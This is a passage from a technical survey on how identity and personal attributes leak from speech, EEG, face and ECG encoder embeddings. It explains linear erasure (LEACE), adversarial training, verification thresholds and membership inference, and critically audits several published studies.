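| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 99.3% (layer 1) | 95.0% (layer 12) |
| Whisper | 97.5% (layer 3) | 92.0% (layer 6) |

The differences look small because 20 speakers are easy to tell apart. On a set of 98 speakers, WavLM scored between 96.5% and 97.7% in layers 0 to 4, but only about 76% in layers 9 to 12. When Zhou and colleagues shortened the vectors to 32 numbers, layer 0 still reached 95.8% and layer 12 fell to 62.7%. Identity was harder to read in layer 12 and less concentrated in a few main directions.

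In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in sound directly. They fitted linear probes to all 49 of its representations, from the input embedding to the last layer. The probes predicted speaker identity best from the early-to-middle layers and much less well from the deeper ones, but the speaker's gender remained much easier to predict. A low identity score at the final layer would therefore not show that other personal attributes could no longer be decoded.

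The decline probably occurs because a speech recogniser has to write down the same words whoever says them, so its training discourages differences between speakers. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) compared three versions of a speech model. The accuracy of linear probes at identifying speakers rose towards the later layers in the basic version and in one trained to recognise speakers, but fell in one trained to transcribe speech. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which transcription models lost almost all speaker identity by the final layers.

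The pattern is not reliable enough to replace measurement. Zhou and colleagues saw speaker accuracy fall with depth even in general-purpose models, contrary to the basic model in *Beyond Decodability*. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) found that speaker information unexpectedly rose again in the final layers of some models. An auditor who wants to know where identity is easiest to read therefore has to probe several depths, as *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* does for brain signals.

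The data-processing inequality also applies between layers. If each layer works only on the complete output of the one before, the final layer cannot contain more information about identity than an earlier one, although the information may be easier for a probe to read there. This limit does not apply to vectors averaged over time, because averaging an early layer can destroy details that the network would have carried forward. The averaged final layer may therefore contain more information about identity than the averaged early one.

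For the wristband company, the early layers matter only if their output leaves the encoder. Suppose the band runs the first three layers to save battery and sends the result to a phone, which runs the rest. Anyone who intercepts the transmission gets an early-layer vector for every half-minute. A probe on the final embedding could seriously underestimate how easily the interceptor could identify the wearer.

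## Why a linear probe at chance does not show that identity is gone

Suppose an encoder turns each sample into a single number. User A's samples come out at −1 and +1 equally often, user B's always come out at 0, and both users contribute equally many samples. A sample at 0 must be B's, and any other sample must be A's. A nearest-neighbour classifier separates the users perfectly, but logistic regression scores 50%.

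Logistic regression fits only one weight here. A positive weight raises A's probability for the samples at +1 but lowers it for those at −1, and the loss on the samples at −1 grows faster than the loss at +1 shrinks. A negative weight has the same problem in reverse. The loss is lowest with a weight of zero, which gives both users a probability of 50% for every sample. More enrolment data would only bring the fitted weight closer to zero.

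A better linear rule exists. An attacker who answers A for every number above 0.5, and B otherwise, is right about all of B's samples and half of A's, or 75% of the time. A logistic regression with a weight of 1 and a constant of −0.5 makes the same choices, but training does not produce it because training minimises the loss, not the number of mistakes. This regression gives A a probability of only 18% for A's samples at −1, so its average loss is 0.78, compared with 0.69 for giving every sample a probability of 50%.

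### What equal averages guarantee

Logistic regression fails here because A and B have the same average embedding, 0. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that, in general, all users have the same average embedding if and only if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor under any convex loss. A constant predictor gives every sample the same probabilities. The loss in logistic regression is convex, meaning that the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of the two losses.

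A linear probe can achieve a lower logistic loss than the best constant prediction exactly when users' average embeddings differ. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on one user's samples is at least its loss on that user's average embedding. If all users share the same average, the probe therefore does no better than if every sample were at that one point, where it would give every sample the same prediction. If the averages differ, starting from the best constant prediction and shifting the weights slightly towards the difference lowers the loss.

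LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, transforms embeddings so that the averages become equal:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an embedding and μ is the average of all embeddings. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract μ and apply W, which rescales and mixes the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable.
2. Apply P, which keeps only the part of the result that lies in the directions where the users' averages differ.
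3. Convert that part back to the original coordinates with W⁺ and subtract it from x.

LEACE makes all users' average embeddings equal, with the smallest mean squared change to the embeddings of any transformation that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. It removes at most N − 1 directions for N users, so up to 49 for 50 wristband wearers. With thousands of wearers and a few hundred coordinates, the averages would probably differ in every direction, and LEACE would have to replace all embeddings with the same vector. In the opening example, the averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and A and B remain perfectly distinguishable.

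The guarantee covers every linear predictor and every convex loss, and it doesn't require training a probe. But it doesn't cover accuracy, as the 75% rule shows, and it holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues measured the difference on photographs of celebrities, using embeddings from four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They fitted the eraser on one group of people, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third. The table gives the range of average AUC over the four encoders.

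| Attacker on the erased embeddings | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained and tested on the eraser's own fitting data | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear probe on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The score in the top row follows from the algebra, so a company that tests its eraser this way will always pass. The small excess in the middle row comes from estimating the averages on a limited sample. In He and colleagues' analysis, the squared difference that remains between the groups' averages is roughly proportional to the length of the embedding divided by the number of fitting samples. More data would improve protection against linear probes but would not stop the neural network. These results concern attributes rather than identities. An identity eraser also equalises the averages only of the users in its fitting data, so it gives no guarantee for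 a customer who joins later.

Even a linear classifier's output can reveal what LEACE removed. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a two-class prediction made from erased embeddings cannot leak the erased property, but predictions with more classes can reveal it completely. In the opening example, suppose a linear activity classifier scores "sitting" as −2x, "walking" as 1 and "running" as 2x, where x is the embedding. It predicts sitting at −1, walking at 0 and running at +1, so someone who sees only the predicted activity knows that "walking" means B and anything else means A.

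### Removing one classifier at a time

*Null It Out* (2020) uses an older method, iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute, deletes the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains. One round is rarely enough because several directions can each partly predict the attribute. Also, when coordinates are correlated, the classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from the difference between the classes' average embeddings, so deleting the weights' direction leaves some of that difference behind.

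Repeated nullspace projection can remove a lot of other information. Belrose and colleagues compared it with LEACE for removing 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's 768-number vectors. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between two groups' averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and disturbed the rest of the space less.

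Nullspace projection removes only the information that a linear classifier can use, however many rounds it runs. In the opening example, the first classifier would perform at chance, so the procedure would stop without removing anything. *From Measurement to Mitigation* uses a projection to remove identity from face embeddings, and a linear probe cannot show whether that works either.

### The Identity Trap study

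*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* applies LEACE directly to identity. The study is about medical accuracy rather than privacy. Its researchers suspected that encoders which seem to detect a disease might be relying on features that identify individual patients. They tested three encoders, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, on four datasets:

- **Mental arithmetic:** 36 people, recorded at rest and while subtracting numbers.
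- **Alzheimer's disease:** 36 patients and 29 healthy people, with one recording each.
- **Sleep deprivation:** 36 people, recorded when rested and after 24 hours without sleep.
- **Stress:** 17 people with 70 recordings between them, though some of the analyses leave out three people.

For each combination, they trained a linear probe to identify the person, then erased identity with LEACE. They trained another linear probe and a neural network with one hidden layer on the erased embeddings. The table gives balanced accuracy.

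| Encoder | Dataset | Chance | Linear probe before | Linear probe after | Neural network after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | Mental arithmetic | 2.8% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| LaBraM | Alzheimer's disease | 1.5% | 93.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| LaBraM | Sleep deprivation | 2.8% | 73.2% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| LaBraM | Stress | 6–7% | 64.7% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| CBraMod | Mental arithmetic | 2.8% | 70.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
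| CBraMod | Alzheimer's disease | 1.5% | 90.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| CBraMod | Sleep deprivation | 2.8% | 73.2% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| CBraMod | Stress | 6–7% | 59.0% | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| REVE | Mental arithmetic | 2.8% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| REVE | Alzheimer's disease | 1.5% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| REVE | Sleep deprivation | 2.8% | 97.3% | 1.1% | 56.4% |
| REVE | Stress | 6–7% | 98.0% | 5.3% | 40.0% |

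After erasure, a small neural network trained on REVE's embeddings of the sleep-deprivation data still identifies the right person more than half the time, twenty times as often as chance. An auditor who used only a linear probe would wrongly conclude that erasure had removed identity from those embeddings. The researchers describe identity as lying on "a removable linear axis", but also report a substantial nonlinear remainder in REVE.

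The paper describes the linear scores after erasure as at chance, but all twelve are below it. A probe that had learned nothing and always gave the same name would score 2.8% on 36 people, not 0.0%. The paper does not specify whether the researchers fitted the eraser on all the EEG windows or only on those used to train the probe. If they had used only the training windows, everyone's training average would be identical, so the linear probe would have nothing to learn and would score about 2.8%.

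The scores therefore suggest that the eraser was fitted on the test windows as well. In that case, each person's average over all windows equals the overall average, which we can call 0. If someone's training windows, four fifths of the total, average +0.1 along some direction, the remaining fifth must average −0.4. The probe learns that this person lies slightly on the positive side, but their test windows lie on the negative side on average, so it is wrong more often than random guessing would be.

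Scores below chance therefore do not indicate extra protection. If a company fitted its eraser on everything it released, an attacker who had names for most of the windows might identify the rest by picking the person the linear probe ranks last. The same effect could have lowered the neural network's scores, some of which are also below chance.

This makes the near-chance results for LaBraM and CBraMod weaker evidence that identity is gone. The amount of data may also matter, because the mental-arithmetic set has only about 47 windows per person, compared with 117 in the sleep-deprivation set. REVE's score of 3.3% on mental arithmetic could mean that little identity information was left, or that the network had too few examples to find it. The study did not test nearest neighbours or a random forest on the erased embeddings.

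Erasing identity also changed how useful the embeddings were for their medical purpose. On mental arithmetic, a linear probe became 6 to 12 percentage points better at telling calculation from rest, presumably because differences between people had been obscuring the difference between the two states. Results were mixed on two other datasets, whose labels have no established EEG marker, ranging from a loss of 18.4 points to a gain of 4.6. The comparison makes no sense for Alzheimer's disease, because all of a person's samples have the same diagnosis. Giving everyone the same average embedding also gives patients and healthy people the same average, so linear probes can no longer detect the diagnosis either.

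#### Where identity appears in the encoder

The researchers also ran the linear identity probe at eight depths in each encoder, without erasing anything. Accuracy rose to between 55% and 99% within the first two or three blocks of layers. They conclude that the encoder amplifies identity into a form that a linear probe can separate.

A linear probe can score low on vectors that still contain information about who the person is. By the data-processing inequality, later blocks cannot add such information. If a probe does poorly on the input to the first block and well three blocks later, the input already contained the information in a form the probe couldn't use. An attacker who receives the early vectors can train a few nonlinear layers to convert it into a usable form, as the blocks do.

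Part of the identity information came from the smooth background of the EEG spectrum, where power falls steadily as frequency rises. Removing this background from the recordings lowered the linear probe's accuracy by 9 to 19 points for LaBraM and CBraMod, but by at most 1.2 points for REVE. A defence that works on one encoder may therefore have little effect on another. Retraining the whole encoder to predict the medical labels increased the share of variation explained by differences between people by 10 to 63 points in all twelve combinations, so an audit of the original encoder would not cover the retrained one.

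### Why a defence tends to beat the probe it was trained against

LEACE edits embeddings after training. Developers can also train the encoder itself to hide identity, usually by adversarial training. They train a second network, the adversary, to predict the private attribute from the embedding, and train the encoder to do its main task while making the adversary fail. The encoder minimises

L_task − λ L_adversary

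where each L is a loss and λ sets how much weight the encoder gives to defeating the adversary.

The adversary can end up at chance while the embedding still contains the attribute, for two reasons. The first is that the encoder only has to hide the attribute from that type of adversary. If the adversary is linear and A's samples all lie at +1, the encoder can defeat it by moving half of them to −1. This recreates the opening example, and a nearest-neighbour classifier can still recover the attribute.

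The adversary may also fail because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. The encoder may move a useful pattern elsewhere in the embedding just after the adversary finds it, so the failure may only mean that the adversary hasn't adapted to the latest changes. The finished embeddings no longer change, so an attacker who receives them can train on them for as long as necessary.

The same pattern appears in defences that don't use adversarial training. When Bindra removed 12 directions, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 18 points but the random forest's fell by less than 3. Belrose and colleagues note that nonlinear erasers designed for one kernel (a way of measuring similarity between embeddings) do not protect well against classifiers that use a different kernel.

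#### From tweets to brain signals

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave an early warning about this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race (using dialect as a proxy), gender or age group. Each attribute had two equally common values, so chance was 50%.

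In one of Elazar and Goldberg's runs, the adversary scored 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, which scored 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it scored 59.7%. Across four combinations of task and attribute, new attackers scored between 56.0% and 63.1%, while the adversaries stayed near 50%. Without adversarial training, attackers scored between 59.4% and 71.5%, so the training removed some of the information, but much less than one would infer from the adversary's score.

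Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had overfitted by hiding the attribute only in its training tweets. Attackers trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the rest still scored 58.1% to 64.3%, so overfitting did not explain the leak. Larger adversaries, a higher λ and several adversaries at once helped in some cases, but none prevented the leak. On race and sentiment, five adversaries lowered the attacker's score to 54.8%, while two raised it to 57.4%. They therefore advise developers to disregard the adversary's score and train a separate attacker afterwards. They note that Li, Baldwin and Cohn's work on private text representations reported only the adversary's score.

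Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, using an adversary to make it hide attributes such as which dataset a sample came from. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, which seemed to show that the encoder had hidden them. But a linear probe, a logistic regression trained afterwards on the finished representation, still recovered considerable information about the attributes. A stronger adversarial term usually reduced the leak, though not steadily. Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too limited, and that some attributes may be correlated with age, in which case the encoder cannot discard them without predicting age less well.

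*NeuroPriv* properly tests what adversarial training can achieve. It uses the same mental-arithmetic recordings as the Identity Trap study, but starts from 17 hand-made measurements of each EEG window, such as the power in each frequency band, and the 136 products of pairs of them. An encoder compresses these while three adversaries try to predict gender, age group and identity from its output. The researchers then discard the adversaries and train three new kinds of attacker on the output: a support vector machine, a random forest and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They report the most accurate one for each attribute.

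| Target | Chance | Original measurements | After NeuroPriv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation or rest (the intended task) | 0.500 | 0.788 | 0.781 |
| Gender | 0.500 | 0.858 | 0.563 |
| Age group | 0.333 | 0.789 | 0.467 |
| Identity | 0.028 | 0.692 | 0.206 |

This is a large reduction in identification with almost no loss in task performance. Simpler defences reduced identification less. In a separate experiment with a different data split, adding random noise lowered it from 0.718 to 0.594, and deleting the eight most revealing measurements lowered it to 0.518.

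An accuracy of 0.206 from a single window is still more than seven times chance. If the wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other 35 people, 50 windows from one unknown person would give the right name about ten votes and each wrong name about one. Real mistakes would cluster on similar people, so voting would help less, but an attacker with many windows would probably still do much better than 0.206. The researchers acknowledge that they used one laboratory dataset and did not test identification across sessions. They also did not include a neural network among the final attackers.

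### What a linear guarantee is worth

A guarantee against linear predictors is useful if the recipient can only use linear predictors. If the wristband company kept the embeddings on its own servers and let partners fit only linear models to them, LEACE would limit what those models could learn about identity, provided that partners saw no multi-class predictions that they could analyse further. Linear erasure may also help against an attacker with too few labelled samples to train a neural network well. A nearest-neighbour attack needs no training, though, so the company should test one before relying on a shortage of labelled samples.

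Linear erasure also takes little compute and can do little harm to other predictions. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Erasing a property harms the permitted task more when the two are closely related. He and colleagues tested LEACE on chest X-rays that a hospital might share for detecting a collapsed lung, and tried to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. A linear model's AUC for detecting the collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Recipients with linear tools lost the most performance, and attackers with nonlinear tools could still infer the tube. An insurer that has the embeddings themselves can replace logistic regression with a random forest by changing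 a line or two of code in common software.

### What retrained and varied attackers add

To test a defence, an auditor should freeze the defended encoder and train new attackers from scratch on its output, as Elazar and Goldberg did. An old probe may fail on defended embeddings only because the defence has moved the information. The attackers should include types the defence was not designed against. For a linear eraser, these should include at least nearest neighbours, a random forest and a neural network, with enough enrolment data to train them. If the defence includes an eraser, the auditor should fit it without the test samples, or the scores may fall below chance for the reason described above.

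The auditor then has to choose the strongest attacker using validation data, and can choose wrongly if there is too little of it. On the X-rays, He and colleagues' selection rule sometimes chose logistic regression when the neural network was better. For one encoder, the chosen attackers had an AUC of 0.648, but the neural network alone reached 0.731. Reporting every attacker's score, including the selected one's, makes such errors visible.

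Even if every possible probe scored at chance, an attacker with other information might still identify people. A simple example adapted from He and colleagues shows how this could happen with the wristband. Wearers A and B each spend half their time walking and half sitting. The embedding is +1 when A walks or B sits, and −1 when A sits or B walks. Each value is equally likely to come from either wearer, so no probe can beat 50% from the embedding alone. Anyone who also knows the activity can name the wearer every time. If the company releases activity labels with its embeddings, the auditor should give those labels to the attackers or train a separate attacker for each activity.

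In the X-ray audit, attackers who knew the diagnosis could still distinguish patients with a tube from those without one after erasure. Among patients with the same diagnosis, their AUC was 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. Another published defence, which subtracts the average difference between the groups, raised the neural network's AUC within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no defence.

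Testing more attackers makes a low score more convincing, but the result still covers only those attackers, with the data and side information they had. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear attacker without damaging the embedding, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. He and colleagues advise organisations that need protection from nonlinear attackers to consider measures outside the embedding, such as restricting access to it and binding recipients by contract.

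## Which privacy question the accuracy answers

Most of the attackers described so far had to pick a name from a list of enrolled users. Other recipients of the embeddings may want to match unnamed records or infer that a wearer is ill. The same embeddings can make one of these tasks easy and another hard.

### Four questions and the data each one needs

| Question | The attacker's task | How to divide the data | Wristband example |
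|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Choose which of N enrolled users produced a new sample | Every user in both training and test, in different recordings | Which policyholder wore this band? |
| Verification | Decide whether two samples come from the same person, who is a stranger to the probe | Different people in training and test, with at least two samples of each test person | Did one unknown wearer produce both vectors? |
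| Attribute inference | Predict a property of a person who is a stranger to the probe | Different people in training and test, with the property known for all of them | Does this wearer have diabetes? |
| Membership inference | Decide whether the encoder's training data included a person or a record | Data used to train the encoder, and comparable data left out of training | Did the company train on this customer? |

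An auditor cannot use one split for all four, because identification needs the same people in training and test, while attribute inference needs different people. For example, an auditor could flip a coin for each of 50 wearers and label all of a wearer's samples "heads" or "tails". A probe that can tell the wearers apart could learn who got heads and score far above 50% on new samples from the same people, even though the labels are random. On new wearers it would score about 50%. If training and test share people, a probe's accuracy on a real attribute such as sex therefore mixes attribute inference with identification.

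Verification can still reveal a person's name. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) uses "linkage" for an attacker matching two records of the same person, and "re-identification" when one of those records also has a name attached. The attacker's calculation is the same in both cases.

In a test of membership inference, the people left out of training (non-members) must come from the same source as the people included in it (members). Training pulls each member's embeddings closer together, so Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, trained 180 face-recognition models and measured how tightly each person's embeddings cluster. When the non-members came from other photograph collections, with different poses, ages or image quality, members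 looked easier to detect than they were, because part of the apparent signal was a difference between collections.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) draws a similar distinction in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, which list "No Linkage" and "No Inference" as separate criteria, along with "No Record Isolation".

### Why an identity probe has no score on strangers

An identity probe can only return a name on its list, so it is wrong about everyone else. If an auditor tested it only on people who weren't on the list, its accuracy would be 0% no matter how much the encoder revealed about identity.

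When some images may show strangers, meaning people who aren't enrolled, one approach is to accept the top name only if its score passes a threshold. Watchlists work this way, and the task is harder than choosing from a closed list. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) reports a closed-set accuracy of 88.7%. On the same embeddings, with a threshold that let through 1% of strangers, only 55.5% of the enrolled people's images were both accepted and correctly named. This rose to 83.7% with a threshold that let through 10% of strangers.

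Closed-set accuracy can also hide differences between encoders. In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026), two encoders identified enrolled cattle 99.5% and 99.9% of the time. At a false-accept rate of 1 in 1,000, they detected and correctly named enrolled cattle 93.6% and 96.1% of the time.

The other way to admit strangers is to drop the names and compare pairs of samples, which is verification.

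### The face-encoder audit

*From Measurement to Mitigation* uses verification to test four general image encoders: CLIP, the copy detector SSCD, and DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. Two face-recognition models, ArcFace and AdaFace, serve as a comparison. The main dataset, CelebA-20, has 20 photographs of each person. The audit uses three groups of people with no overlap:

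1. On 320 people, the researchers train a linear map W that makes embeddings of the same person more similar and embeddings of different people less similar. The score for two embeddings z and z′ is the cosine similarity of zW and z′W.
2. On 80 other people, they choose a threshold that should accept about 1 in 10,000 pairs of photographs showing different people.
3. On a final 80 people, they count how many pairs showing the same person score above that threshold.

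The resulting share is the true-accept rate at a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000. The threshold is strict because a large photograph collection contains many pairs of different people. The table gives the range of results with 1, 4 and 16 labelled images per person. The last two columns show the effect of using a projection as a defence, fitted on either CelebA-20 or a second dataset, VGGFace2-20.

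| Encoder | Original | CelebA-20 projection | VGGFace2-20 projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 93.7–94.0% | – | – |
| AdaFace | 93.6–94.2% | – | – |
| CLIP | 16.4–19.8% | 11.9–15.4% | 10.2–10.9% |
| SSCD | 6.6–9.8% | 3.6–4.4% | 3.4–4.5% |
| DINOv3 | 4.5–6.8% | 2.1–2.8% | 1.9–2.5% |
| DINOv2 | 4.5–5.7% | 3.5–4.4% | 3.7–4.2% |

General encoders are much worse than face-recognition models at matching strangers' faces under this rule. The researchers also used four published methods to try to rebuild faces from embeddings. A face-recognition model accepted 67% to 100% of the faces rebuilt from ArcFace embeddings as the right person, but at most 9% of those rebuilt from the general encoders' embeddings.

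We can infer little about identification from these results. An attacker choosing among 50 enrolled people succeeds if the right person scores higher than the other 49, even if that score would not pass a threshold that excludes almost every stranger. CLIP or DINOv2 embeddings could therefore fail the strict verification test and still allow accurate identification from a short list.

The researchers varied how much of the background was visible and found that the general encoders also relied heavily on it. Some accepted pairs may therefore match because the two photographs share a setting, just as wristband samples can match because they come from the same session.

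#### Whether the projection reaches chance

The projection is a form of linear erasure. The researchers compute the average embedding of each of the 320 training people, find the directions in which these averages vary most, and delete 192 of those directions (256 for DINOv2). In the abstract, they describe linear access to identity after this step as "near-chance".

If embeddings revealed nothing about identity, same-person pairs would pass the threshold 0.01% of the time, the same rate as different-person pairs. After projection, 10.2% to 15.4% of same-person pairs on CelebA-20 still pass with CLIP, more than 1,000 times the chance rate. Even DINOv3's lowest rate, 1.9%, is 190 times chance. The paper's text describes the rates after projection as low single digits on both datasets, which is wrong for CLIP on CelebA-20.

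When the projection was fitted on VGGFace2-20, it reduced CLIP's rate on that dataset to between 0.1% and 2.7%. The projection fitted on CelebA-20 did worse on VGGFace2-20. It raised CLIP's rate from 3.5% to 13.0% with one labelled image per person, though it lowered the rate to 4.6% with either 4 or 16 images.

The paper argues that a projection should transfer between datasets because identity lies in nearly the same directions in both. Its evidence is that the best-aligned pair of directions, one from each dataset, has a cosine above 0.99. This is a weak test because two unrelated 192-dimensional subspaces of CLIP's 512-dimensional space would typically contain a pair with a cosine of about 0.97, and the figure doesn't measure how well the remaining directions align.

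The neural network verifier's low acceptance rate after projection may reflect poor training or an unsuitable threshold more than a lack of identity information. On CelebA-20, it accepted 18.3% to 26.9% of CLIP's same-person pairs before projection and only 0.5% to 1.8% afterwards. But the linear verifier still accepted 11.9% to 15.4% on the same projected embeddings, so an attacker would use that one instead.

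The projection preserves most of the encoders' usefulness for other tasks. CLIP and the two DINO encoders kept at least 93% of their accuracy at classifying everyday images, and SSCD kept at least 83%.

All four researchers work for Persona, an identity-verification company. According to the paper, such companies want to detect reused or manipulated images without using biometrics, which privacy law restricts. A finding that general encoders barely expose identity would be commercially useful to them. That is a reason to check the abstract against the table, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

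#### Measuring one false accept in 10,000

The CelebA-20 test set has about 6,400 pairs showing different people, so the smallest nonzero false accept rate it can measure is about 1 in 6,400, or 0.016%. At the intended rate of 0.01%, the expected number of false accepts is 0.64. Even if all 6,400 pairs were independent and none were falsely accepted, the true rate could be as high as about 0.047% at 95% confidence. VGGFace2-20 has about 16,000 pairs showing different people, which is just enough to measure the intended rate, with 1.6 false accepts expected.

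The paper's rule requires at least 10,000 different-person pairs for choosing the threshold. CelebA-20 falls short of this minimum if the 80 people used for that step supply the same number of pairs as the 80 test people.

The pairs are not independent either. Eighty people form only 3,160 pairs, and someone who resembles many others affects dozens of them. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) derives the false-accept rate that a given number of people can guarantee. Suppose an auditor divides 80 people into 40 separate pairs and accepts a new pair as the same person only if it scores higher than all 40. If the new pair is two different people drawn from the same population, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 41 pairs, so the false-accept rate is at most 1/41, or 2.4%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 10,000 this way would take about 20,000 people. Khazem proves that no threshold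 fixed in advance can do much better in the worst case, a population in which a few people resemble almost everyone.

Khazem's alternative also compares each of the two new samples with all the calibration samples. It ranks the new pair among all 3,321 pairs that 82 people can form, which lowers the smallest guaranteed rate to 0.03%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 10,000 with this method requires 140 people, which is still more than the face audit used to set its threshold.

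These guarantees hold for any population, and an ordinary threshold may do better on a particular set of faces. But in Khazem's experiments on images of products, birds, cars and landmarks, setting the threshold from all available pairs, as is usual, produced up to 2.87 times the intended false-accept rate.

An inaccurate threshold could not plausibly explain the gap between 94% for ArcFace and 5% for DINOv2, but it matters more for smaller differences. In the face audit's separate experiment on how many directions to delete, deleting 192 directions lowered CLIP from 7.3% to 3.5% on CelebA-20 with 16 labelled images. The main results for the same settings are 19.8% and 13.0%. This discrepancy, which is not explained in the paper, is larger than the effect of the projection.

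The number of same-person pairs may contribute. Labelled images take up 16 of each person's 20 photographs, leaving four for testing. These form six pairs per person, or 480 in total.

### The joint audit of EEG encoders

Tai tests the same EEG embeddings for several kinds of leakage. The main experiments use BIOT, an encoder pretrained on EEG, and recordings of 20 people.

**Identification.** Tai assigns each test window to an enrolled person, for example the one whose average embedding is closest. Accuracy was 91.6% when the windows were divided at random, compared with 5% by chance. It fell to 81.6% when there was a time gap between the enrolment and test windows.

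To test attribute inference, Tai trains a decoder to predict from the embedding how strong the EEG signal is at different frequencies. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values, minus the highest correlation that the same kind of decoder reaches on random or shuffled embeddings, so zero means no leakage. The score was 0.860 when the same people appeared in the training and test data, and 0.477 to 0.485 when the two sets had no people in common. The higher score may partly reflect recognition of the people.

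Signal strength at a given frequency is not obviously private, so Tai also tested a more concrete attribute. A logistic regression trained on eight people's embeddings from another encoder, LaBraM, predicted which of five sleep stages five other people were in with a balanced accuracy of 50.9%. Always guessing one stage would score 20%.

A membership inference attack, which tries to tell training samples from other samples, had an AUC of 0.556, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. A stronger attack scored between 0.50 and 0.70 across eight settings. Both attacks targeted small classifiers trained on the embeddings, so the low scores do not show whether an attacker could tell whose recordings had trained the encoder.

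Tai's identification results cover only enrolled people. The audit has no verification test, so it doesn't show whether someone could match two unlabeled recordings of the same unenrolled person.

An organisation that ran only one of these tests would reach a different decision depending on its choice:

| Test | Result | Decision it would support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Search for near-copies among neighbouring raw windows | None found | Release |
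| Membership inference | AUC 0.556 | Release |
| Identification with BIOT, 20 enrolled people | 91.6% | Withhold from anyone with named recordings of them |
| Identification with LaBraM, 13 people in a sleep study | 20.0% | Release |
| Attribute inference with BIOT on unseen people | About 0.48 above controls | Withhold |

The decisions differ because the tests apply to different recipients. A research partner without named recordings can infer attributes from BIOT's embeddings but cannot name anyone, while an employer with named recordings of its staff can do both. In the sleep study, identification was weak (chance is 7.7%), but the attribute score on unseen people was 0.543, higher than BIOT's, so an identity audit alone would have passed the embeddings that reveal more about attributes.

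A defence can also protect against one attack but not another. When Tai added strong random noise to BIOT's embeddings, identification fell to 26.0%, but the attribute score remained 0.345. With LaBraM and a third encoder, EEGPT, identification fell to about 17%, but the attribute scores were still 0.313 and 0.215.

Tai explains this with a simplified model. If α is the strength with which the embedding encodes the attributes and σ² is the variance of the noise, the correlation between decoded and true attributes is

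1 / √(1 + σ²/α)

It declines gradually, to 0.71 when σ² equals α and 0.45 when σ² is four times α. Identification can fail at a much smaller σ² if the users' averages lie close together, because a little noise is then enough to move a sample nearer to another user's average.

An attribute attacker can use a decoder made for a different encoder than the released one. Tai trained a decoder on one encoder's embeddings, then fitted a linear map from a second encoder's embeddings to the first's, using recordings passed through both. The decoder still worked on unseen people in all six combinations of source and target encoders, with average scores between 0.244 and 0.435.

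Tai combines the results into a release rule that takes the attribute score, subtracts the amount by which the membership score exceeds 0.5, and blocks release if the difference is clearly positive. All eight settings failed the rule. It is a reasonable way to find attribute leakage that a membership test would miss, but it shouldn't be used to rank encoders, because an encoder with the same attribute leakage and more membership leakage would get a lower and apparently better score. Tai accepts that the two quantities have different units and also reports them separately.

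#### Membership leakage elsewhere

The weak membership results for EEG do not generalise to all physiological encoders. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) tested encoders for the heart's electrical signal. Some were trained by contrast, which teaches an encoder to place matching samples close together and others apart. In the smallest groups of people, a nearest-neighbour probe on these encoders' embeddings detected every training subject at a false-positive rate of 1%. Encoders trained to fill in masked stretches of signal leaked much less through their embeddings.

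Öztürk and Marcel found that the number of people in the training data affected membership leakage more than the size of the network or the choice of training loss. The more people they trained on, the harder it was to distinguish members from comparable non-members. An encoder trained on a few dozen wristband customers might therefore reveal who was in its training data, while one trained on 100,000 might not, even if identity probes scored the same on both.

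### Encoders that rank differently on identity and sex

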